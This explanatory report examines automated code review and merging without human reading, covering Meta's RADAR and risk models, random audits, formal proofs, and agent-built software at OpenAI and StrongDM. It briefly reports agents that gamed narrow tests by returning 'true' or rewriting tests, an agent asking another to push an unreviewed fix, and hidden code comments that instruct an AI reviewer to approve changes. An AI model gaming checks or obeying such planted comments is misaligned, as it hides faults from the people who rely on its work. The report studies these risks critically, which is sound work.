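In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model for the same purpose, using the title, test plan and code of past changes and whether each had caused an incident. They tested it on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents.

| Changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
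|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Both models did much better than chance, but incidents are so rare that most warnings were still false. The tenth of changes that the language model rated riskiest contained about 18,100 changes, of which about 129, or fewer than one in a hundred, caused incidents. The safer half still contained about 35 of the 305 changes that caused incidents.

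### An AI-written change in RADAR

Adams and colleagues describe RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which combines a risk score with rules, an AI reviewer and automated checks. It might assess, for example, a change in which RACER, Meta's agent for routine code changes, deletes an unused function.

RADAR sorts changes by whether a person or software wrote them, then sorts the software-written changes by tool. Some tools make one fixed edit wherever it applies, such as replacing an old function name. Meta can approve such a tool once, after which no AI reviewer reads its individual changes. RACER's output varies, so RADAR has to check each change RACER makes.

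RACER works from runbooks, which are instructions for one kind of job. The runbook for deleting unused code must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have a minimum number of merged changes, with few reverts and few rejections by people. A daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes limits how much damage it could do before someone noticed. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks, including those that have caused incidents. It also excludes any with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents do not alter the testing system unsupervised.

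The change must not touch open-source code, code covered by American financial reporting rules, or code that needs additional reviews. It must also have a low enough risk score. Meta sets the limits as percentiles. The usual limit for RACER is P20, which admits only the 20 percent of changes with the lowest scores, and runbooks with a strong record get P50. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own limits. One has relaxed them so much that the score effectively no longer filters software-written changes, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

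The AI reviewer sorts the edits in a change into safe and risky categories. The safe categories are deleting unused code, formatting, comments, logging, new tests and reorganisation that leaves behaviour unchanged. The risky ones are bugs, security weaknesses, slow code, major restructuring and high complexity. The reviewer accepts a change only if all the edits are safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any risk, the change goes to a person. The confidence threshold is hard to interpret because Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty.

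If the deletion also passes the automated checks, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The delay protects the code only if somebody looks at the change in that time.

### A human-written change in RADAR

Suppose a developer at Meta adds a line that records failed logins. RADAR checks that the developer has a suitable job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or has merged more than ten changes in the past year. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The developer must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding when the software fails.

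The change must be finished, its tests must be in an acceptable state, and no reviewer may have rejected it. It must not contain certain phrases or touch certain files. The AI reviewer then reads it, and the change's risk score must normally be among the lowest 5 percent.

About 26 percent of changes pass RADAR's first step. The developer can then merge the change immediately and have a person review it afterwards, or wait for a human review before merging. In a second step, RADAR applies stricter criteria to determine whether the later review is needed.

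The default limit is much stricter for human-written changes than for RACER's. This makes some sense because a RACER runbook does the same narrow job hundreds of times and builds up a track record, while a developer's next change may be unlike any before it.

### What the results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

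These results show that Meta can merge a very large number of changes this way without a large rise in incidents. They do not show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause incidents whoever reviewed them. Selection alone can make a large difference. In Abreu and colleagues' test on data from 2023, when Meta's normal process included human review, changes in the safer half were about one eighth as likely to cause an incident as changes in the riskier half. RADAR often uses stricter limits than P50 and adds several other filters, so a much larger difference between its changes and the rest is unsurprising. It also removes safe changes from the comparison group, which makes the remaining changes riskier on average.

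The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. If they counted only incidents from changes that RADAR merged, the rate per merged change would be about one thirtieth of the rate for other changes, not one fiftieth.

Meta also relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50 during the rollout. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe, but they report only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after the change.

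According to a footnote to the incident rate, experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults, since the literal reading is almost true by definition for changes that no person reviewed.

That would be meaningful evidence, particularly since faults tend to look more obvious in hindsight. But the footnote leaves out the number of incidents and how the experts decided. The experts would also have needed to judge incidents from human-reviewed changes in the same way. Reviewers had missed all of those faults, so the experts might well have said that most were too hard to catch.

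Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from submission to closing by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70 percent. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77 percent.

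The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35 percent. Medians cannot simply be added together, but faster review alone seems unlikely to explain the larger drop. RADAR's changes were probably simpler and needed fewer revisions, which is another sign that the two groups differed from the start.

A fair comparison would randomly split changes that had passed every stage of RADAR, merging half without human review and sending the other half to people. Comparing the two groups by their incident rates would require a huge number of changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual incident rate at about two in a thousand changes. One fiftieth of that is four in 100,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one method doubled this rate, Meta would need roughly 590,000 changes in each group, and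 people would have to review every change in one of them. An experiment would need far fewer changes if it instead measured defects found by careful later inspection.

The approach is already spreading without such an experiment. RADAR excludes open-source code, but InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, now uses a system modelled on RADAR. In that system, an AI reviewer can approve changes from the project's maintainers.

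### What risk scores miss

A model trained on past incidents is poor at recognising new kinds of fault. Suppose an agent connects the ticket site to an outside service the company has never used. The files are new, so they have no history of incidents, and the code may resemble hundreds of harmless changes. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may become less accurate over time and need retraining. But retraining can help a model recognise a new kind of fault only after that fault has caused incidents.

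Harm can also build up over many small changes. If 200 changes each make the ticket site's payment page five milliseconds slower, customers end up waiting an extra second, although no single change deserved a high score. Duplicated functions also add up to a serious problem, even though each one is harmless. A daily cap on each runbook slows this kind of damage but does not reveal it.

Authors may also find ways to lower a change's risk score without making the code safer, which would make the score a less reliable measure of risk. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, Meta's tool recommends a fuller test plan and smaller changes. A coding agent can write a long test plan in seconds and split a risky change into parts that each look routine.

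Some damage never appears in an incident report. If the site exposes customers' bookings and nobody notices, the model is trained to treat the change that caused it as safe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fix faults without reporting an incident, and that it can be hard to identify the cause when several changes merge close together.

Even when companies do write incident reports, many can fail to yield usable training examples. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's video service, began with 377 reports of incidents caused by a change. It included only changes that could be confidently linked to an incident, which left 149 risky changes to learn from. This makes the labels more accurate, but a model trained on them may be worse at recognising the kinds of fault that are hardest to trace.

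A risk score for code also does not cover changes to configuration, the settings that control how software runs. Meta (2025) notes that these changes are another large source of incidents, and that its models for predicting their risk are at an earlier stage than its models for code.

### Random audits of unread changes

A team can look for these problems by choosing some unread changes at random and reading them carefully after they merge. If a share p of the unread changes is bad, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

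1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of changes are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A sample of about 300 raises the chance to 95 percent.

| Share of unread changes that are bad | Chance that 100 include one | Chance that 300 include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

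An audit finds a problem this often only if the auditor recognises every bad change in the sample. If 1 percent of changes are bad but the auditor recognises only half of them, the second row applies instead of the first. That is realistic, since even the slow, careful reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's records found only a little more than half of the defects in their own code. A team can estimate how many bad changes its auditors miss by secretly adding changes with known faults to the sample.

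The required sample size barely depends on how many changes the team merges, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Audits therefore take relatively little of a large company's time. If a typical change has 60 lines, an auditor who reads 300 lines an hour needs about 60 hours to read 300 changes, whether they are drawn from 15,000 changes or a million. A small team that merges 100 unread changes a week would have to read every one from three weeks to reach 300.

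A team can use an audit to estimate how common bad changes are, but an audit is a poor way to catch any particular one. If the team samples 300 of 15,000 changes, it has a 98 percent chance of missing a single disastrous change. The audit also happens after the merge, when the change may already have done harm. A team can sample more heavily from payment code or from a newly introduced agent's changes, as long as it chooses at random within each group and does not reveal in advance which changes it will read.

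Audits could also test RADAR more fairly. Auditors could read equally low-risk changes, some approved by software and others by people, without knowing which group each change came from. Careful auditors would find far more defects than the few that cause incidents, so a useful comparison would need thousands of changes rather than a million.

### Whether people read the risky changes more closely

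Automatic approval is supposed to free people to spend more time on risky changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested one way to encourage this at Meta. Over five weeks, they randomly assigned 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 percent either to normal review or to a process that added a recommended reviewer. The new process also required developers to give a reason if they tried to merge without resolving the risk warning.

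The additional reviewer increased comments by about 6 percent, but the time reviewers spent looking at the changes rose by only 0.97 percent. Authors abandoned 13 percent more changes, and the number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk limit rose by almost 10 percent. These are relative increases. The lower scores might mean the code was safer, or authors might have changed whatever lowered the model's score. The experiment did not measure whether incidents fell.

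Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often did not know the code, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a new recommendation system that gave more weight to experience with the files and past work with the author. They compared it with the old system on 5,372 changes. Recommended reviewers wrote 9.9 percent more comments and total viewing time rose by 10.8 percent, but the total number of comments did not clearly change. Choosing someone who knows the code seems to lead to more reading than adding another reviewer, though the evidence on viewing time is only moderately strong and the trial lasted two weeks.

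### Directing attention within a change

A tool can also point reviewers to the parts of a change that need the most attention. This is especially appealing for long changes, because reviewers tend to read the last files less carefully than the first.

Liu and colleagues highlighted the blocks of edited code with the highest total attention weights in the risk model. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each piece of text influences its output. They tested this method on changes that had caused real outages, in which experts had marked the faulty lines. The top two blocks made up 26 percent of the lines on average and included a faulty line in 54 percent of the changes.

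That is about twice the rate expected from choosing a quarter of the lines at random, if only one line was faulty. But a reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would have missed the fault in nearly half of the changes. Most of the percentages fit a total of 26 changes, so the test was probably small. Of 55 responses from developers who tried the tool, 48 were negative. Developers complained that it highlighted tests, automatically generated code and routine patterns. The model may also give weight to code that makes a change look safer, so a highlighted block is not necessarily risky.

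*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system at Meta. It infers the developer's intent from sources such as the conversation with the coding agent, without looking at the code. A model separately summarises what the code does, and another compares that summary with the intent. If a developer asked an agent to stop double charges on the ticket site and the agent also rewrote the refund rules, the system should report the difference, which the paper calls drift.

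The system's rating matched a human judge's on 64 percent of 118 changes, using five drift levels, and it was much more accurate at the extremes than in the middle. When authors saw their drift score, they reduced it by almost 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than authors who did not see theirs. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may simply have been more careful. The drift score also doesn't detect a bad request. If the developer wrongly asked the agent to block every second payment attempt, code that did exactly that would get a perfect score.

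Another part of the system, Spotlight, ranks the places in a change that most need a person's attention. Maddila and colleagues compared it with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 298 changes, 208 of which contained a problem that a human reviewer had identified.

| Changes with a known problem | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged anything at all | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Pointed to the right place in its top five | 3.0% | 9.8% |
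| Share of known problems found | 3.3% | 9.7% |

Spotlight did better than the existing tool, but its top five suggestions missed the known problem in about 90 percent of these changes. Some of its other suggestions may have been useful, since human reviewers don't find everything. Part of its advantage seems to come from flagging more changes of every kind. If the paper's combined scores are simple averages, Spotlight flagged about 38 percent of the changes without known problems, compared with 5 percent for the existing tool.

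Reviewers can reasonably use highlights like these to decide what to read first, but skipping the rest is unsafe. Reviewers given AI comments already tend to stay near the lines those comments mention.

Meta also uses Spotlight to decide whether a colleague must review a change before it is merged. If drift is low and Spotlight flags nothing, the author can declare the change correct and merge it without that review. But Spotlight flagged nothing in about 42 percent of the changes with known problems, so any of those with low drift could have skipped review too.

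Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to these self-reviewed changes, but developers had reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of standard changes. The paper does not give the number of self-reviewed changes, and a single revert among about 300 would produce the same rate, so the difference could be chance. Teams had also opted in to the trial. Until Meta publishes larger numbers, the revert rate is a reason for caution, and the absence of traced defects is weak evidence that authors can safely review their own changes without a second reader.

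## Tests, proofs and merging without a human reader

When engineers at Meta merge their own changes, at least one person should have read the code. Some teams have dropped even that requirement and judge a change by what the code does when it runs. People on these teams still need to decide what the code should do and write it down as tests or as a specification, a statement of what a program must do. A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so people have less to read, but nobody checks anything it leaves out.

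### What tests can miss

Anthropic describes two kinds of test. In an example-based test, a developer picks one case, such as two quick clicks on the payment button, and compares the result with the expected one. In a property-based test, someone states a rule that should always hold, and software looks for inputs that break it. An agent at Anthropic inferred such rules from existing code and used them to find bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three popular Python packages. People checked the bugs before reporting them.

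Fuzz tests also generate large numbers of inputs, but they mostly check for crashes and similar failures, so nobody has to specify the correct output. That makes them easy to write but poor at finding logic bugs, such as the ticket site charging children the adult fare without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

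A person who relies on tests instead of reading the code has to read the tests, or at least know which cases they cover. Reading the tests does not always save time, because the tests for a delicate change can be longer than the change.

### A correct program that does the wrong thing

Suppose the ticket site's team writes down the rule behind its fix for double charges: any two charges to the same customer must be at least 60 seconds apart. An agent writes code that ignores any payment request arriving less than 60 seconds after the customer's last charge. The code passes the two-click test, and a proof could show that it follows the rule for every customer at all times.

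| What the customer does | What the site does | Does the rule hold? | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button twice in two seconds | Charges once | Yes | Yes |
| Buys an outward ticket, then a return ticket 40 seconds later | Ignores the second purchase | Yes | No |
| Presses again after 70 seconds because the page has frozen | Charges twice for one ticket | Yes | No |

The code satisfies the team's rule, yet it loses one sale and overcharges another customer. A site that never charged anybody would also satisfy the rule. More tests of the same rule would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the rule.

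A better rule is that each order a customer confirms leads to exactly one charge. A reviewer might well think of this rule after a minute with the original sentence, without reading any code. But the reviewer has to consider return tickets and frozen pages, and the better rule still allows the site to charge the wrong price.

### Releasing to a few customers first

A team can also use a staged release to limit the harm from faults that its tests miss. It gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches for trouble, and gradually extends it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back to the previous version. This doesn't require anyone to read the code, though someone still has to choose what to measure and what counts as trouble.

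Suppose the ticket site takes 50,000 payments a day and a faulty change overcharges one payment in 1,000. If the team gives the new version to 1 percent of customers for a day, that version handles about 500 payments, and the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 percent. With 10 percent of customers, that chance drops below 1 percent, and about five people pay too much. A graph of failed payments would still look normal, because the overcharged payments went through. The team finds out only if a customer complains or it compares the prices it charged with those it advertised.

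Rolling back restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did. The team can refund five customers, but strangers who have read customers' bookings will still know what was in them. Staged release therefore works best for faults that show up quickly and have reversible effects. It offers much less protection when a change alters the rules on who can see a customer's data.

### What a proof covers

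Tests and trial releases check only a sample of a program's behaviour, while a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification in a formal language, a person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) describes this as ideal work for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

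Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which also explains what the proofs cover.

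The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz-testing open-source software. Claude worked on 239 entry points, each a small test program that feeds input to part of a library. It proved that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition written into the code, for example that a decompressed file must match the original. If a test contains no assertions, the proof rules out crashes and memory errors but does not show that the library's output is correct.

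The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They assume a single-threaded program, compiled for a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, so they run different compiled code, and many programs use multiple threads, which can cause additional faults. The processor limit is starting to ease, as Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof of the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux.

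Claude's proofs are too long for a human to review by reading. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take 600,000 hours, or roughly 300 working years. Nobody needs to read them, because the core of the Rocq proof system checked every step.

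But Rocq cannot determine whether the properties were the right ones to prove. Whoever wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen what to check, and OpenNET reports that the project converted those tests into formal specifications automatically. A mistake in the conversion, or a test that checks something trivial, could produce a valid proof of little value. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic published some of the proofs and specifications and invited independent verification, but the article names nobody who had vetted the properties.

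### Bugs in verified software

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows where faults can remain. Its author fuzz-tested a program for zlib, a common compression format, that came with proofs written in a language called Lean. A summary quoted by jmason.ie (2026) reports 105 million runs without a single memory error in the program's own code.

The tests found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that was assumed correct in the proofs. The software is excellent by any normal standard, but a team would have been wrong to take "verified" to mean free of bugs.

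Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software formally verified and instead state which properties have been proved. Keles points out that a person can easily check a bug report, but a proof depends on definitions and models that are hard to check. In the past, the people who verified well-known systems staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the results closely. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, so expert review can no longer keep up, and proofs would have the same shortage of careful readers as code.

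Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they benefit if customers believe specifications need experts. But *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from another company, Succinct, supports their conclusion. A mistake in the definitions that the proofs relied on made one theorem weaker than the company's paper had claimed. Claude had not cheated, and had proved the stronger version internally. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the material easier for people to inspect.

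For some jobs, the saving in reading is still huge. VentureBeat describes a customer of Theorem that needed a faster version of an old program. Theorem's system produced 16,000 lines of code, which the customer deployed without reading. The customer relied on a specification of a few hundred lines and on automated checks that the code matched it. At 300 lines an hour, the code would have taken about 53 hours to read and the specification one or two. However, the specification condensed a 1,500-page document, and someone had to make sure that nothing important was missing. Few teams have such a detailed description of what their software should do, and a team building a new feature usually starts with just a paragraph.

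### A million lines at OpenAI

Two teams have published accounts of building software without needing anyone to read the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. In five months, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 merged changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

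People may review changes but do not have to. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews, and revises it until those agents approve it. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, fix it, and record a second video of the product working. An engineer can check the videos quickly, but each shows only the case the agent chose to record.

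Three people could not have read all the code. Reading a million lines at 300 an hour takes about 3,300 hours, and three people working 40 hours a week for five months have about 2,600. Reviewing every change would have taken even longer, because agents must have rewritten many lines.

The team instead turned its standards into automatic checks. For example, code in one layer of the product may depend only on certain other layers, and a program rejects any change that breaks this rule. Few other checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later and lets the change through. Lopopolo argues that mistakes take little effort to correct, while waiting holds up a lot of work. He acknowledges that this approach would be irresponsible for a team with less output.

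The approach made the code harder to maintain. Codex copied patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They later wrote down their principles and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. The team does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

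Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, so the method can produce working software. Lopopolo gives no figures for defects, outages or reverts, and does not say how many of the 1,500 changes a person read. The product was an internal trial version with a few outside testers, and its users could probably tolerate faults that a bank's customers would not. The team wrote all of its code under these rules from the start, whereas most companies have old code that nobody has organised for agents.

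### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, so a fault could let an intruder in. One of its AI team's rules, listed in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two engineers in July 2025.

The team soon found that tests were not enough. Given a narrow test, an agent would write code that returned "true", which passed the test but did nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code.

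The team therefore writes "scenarios" that describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stores them outside the code. A language model judges the results, because much of the software uses AI and can succeed in more than one way. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user.

Satisfaction is an average, so it can hide a rare but serious failure. If 1,000 attempts score 99 percent, ten of them failed. Nine might have shown a clumsy message while the tenth gave a former employee access to the payroll, but a team that watches only the score would treat all ten the same.

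StrongDM's agents built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team can also use them to rehearse failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked largely from the services' public documentation. If an agent misreads the documentation, the product and the imitation may contain the same mistake, and the scenarios will pass anyway. The team partly guards against this by requiring the imitations to work with widely used software that connects to the real services.

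McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Willison calculates that this is about $20,000 a month per engineer, and doubts the approach would be attractive at that price.

McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores, defects, security findings or incidents. The account shows that a small team can build substantial software this way, including one released program of about 32,000 lines, but not whether the software is secure enough for its purpose. An independent security test would help answer that without requiring anyone at StrongDM to break the rule.

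### The case against mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that other teams should also merge most changes without human review. It claims that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost, that human review of AI-written code provides no real assurance, and that the drawbacks of mandatory human review now outweigh its benefits. The paper presents no new data and relies on existing studies.

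To show what agents can do, Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The share that agents could solve rose from under 2 percent to more than 70 percent in about two years, and agents have improved since. But SWE-bench counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests, so it doesn't measure whether agents notice what the tests leave out. Among studies of AI reviewers, the paper relies most on ones from 2022 and 2023, which are weak evidence about current tools. Anthropic's estimate of how many past bugs its automated reviews would have caught does not show whether people would have caught more.

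The other goals of review need separate arguments. Agents can probably enforce a consistent style as well as people can. Monperrus proposes that an agent spread knowledge by writing an explanation of each change as it merges. The explanation may be clearer than a busy colleague's comments, but developers learn from it only if they read it, and they already have too little time to read. Monperrus lists team awareness as a goal but never explains how agents would serve it. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

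The second claim is partly right. Monperrus argues that people approve agents' code because it looks correct, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper's source for this is a 2015 article that predates coding agents, but the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company and the rising approval rates on GitHub also suggest it.

Human review may still provide some assurance, because it can catch some faults while giving people too much confidence about the rest. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers became stricter after agents arrived, and at Anthropic human review stopped a fix that one Claude agent had asked another to push. Monperrus's argument about capacity is stronger, at least for teams whose output has tripled.

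Monperrus supports the third claim by noting that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on review. The paper asserts that the benefit has fallen below this cost but does not calculate it. If q is the share of changes with a serious fault that AI review has missed, h the share of those faults that a person would catch, and L the average loss from one of them, human review pays for itself when

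q × h × L > cost of the review

A 61-line change, the median at He and colleagues' company by the end of the study, takes about 12 minutes to read, which costs $20 if a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. If 1 percent of changes contain a fault that automated checks missed, and a person would catch half of those faults, reviewing a change is worthwhile when the average fault would cost more than $4,000. Whether to review therefore depends on the change. A fault in a correction to a help page would never cost that much, but a fault in a change to the refund rules easily could. Better AI reviewers leave fewer faults for a person to catch, which raises the threshold.

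Monperrus accepts much of this, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. This last exception could be very large. On the ticket site, nobody had told the agent about return tickets, and nobody knew that the information was missing. A team can send changes that involve payments to a person, but it can't identify which changes depend on requirements that no one has thought to write down.

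One objection is that AI reviewers may miss faults or share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. In response, Monperrus recommends using several different models and specialised security reviewers, and training reviewers to admit uncertainty. These measures should help, but less than they would if the models' errors were independent.

An attacker can also hide a code comment in a change that tells the AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that it does not affect human reviewers. This is a good reason for open-source projects that accept changes from strangers to keep a person in the process, even though such projects have the greatest shortage of reviewers.

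In reply to concerns about design and ethics, Monperrus argues that neither belongs in the review of individual changes. In this view, teams should settle the design in separate documents and meetings, and consider privacy and fairness when they set requirements and after release. That is sensible for decisions people make in advance, but agents sometimes add features that nobody requested, which a discussion of requirements can't cover beforehand.

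### Who answers for unread code

Even if AI reviewers found every fault that people find, someone would still have to answer for the faults they missed. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks who would be liable if StrongDM's access software failed because of an error no person had seen. Liability might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that made the model, or the company that sold the product. The article argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties all developed on the assumption that somebody had looked at the work.

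It also describes a problem for customers. A seller could truthfully say that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it, and its satisfaction score was high enough, but the buyer would have no standard for judging whether that was acceptable. The contract would probably contain the same disclaimers that software companies have used for decades.

The article is less convincing when it predicts that nobody will know why such software failed or how to fix it. Agents can investigate failures too, as Claude did with Anthropic's crashing training jobs. The article also understates people's role, since StrongDM's engineers choose and shape the scenarios. A company could make one of them responsible for the scenarios and the decision to release. That person could explain what the team had tested, but could not explain how the code works without reading it or asking an agent.

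Some guidance requires human review. OWASP's calls for it on every change, while Debian, whose members voted against banning AI, expects contributors to review and understand AI output before they submit it. Either rule gives a project someone to hold responsible, but a reviewer can formally comply with OWASP's by approving a change carelessly.

Binding rules tend to be less specific about who reads the code. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before releasing it. If they do this manually, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change. The standard also allows automated review, so an AI tool could review the code. But it separately requires authorised parties to approve changes to live systems, and a company would struggle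 to argue that a language model is an authorised party.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main American law on controls over financial reporting, requires managers of listed companies to assess those controls. It does not mention code review, but auditors commonly expect that no one person can both write a change to a financial system and release it. The law doesn't rule out using an AI reviewer as a control, but the company would have to convince its auditors that the control works. Meta keeps code covered by these rules out of its automatic approval system.

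Separating these duties is meant to stop fraud as well as mistakes. A developer who wants to divert refunds to a private account has to deceive a second person or persuade them to take part. An AI reviewer can provide a similar barrier only if the developer has no control over it. On many teams, the same developer can direct the coding agent, edit the AI reviewer's rules file, and merge the result.
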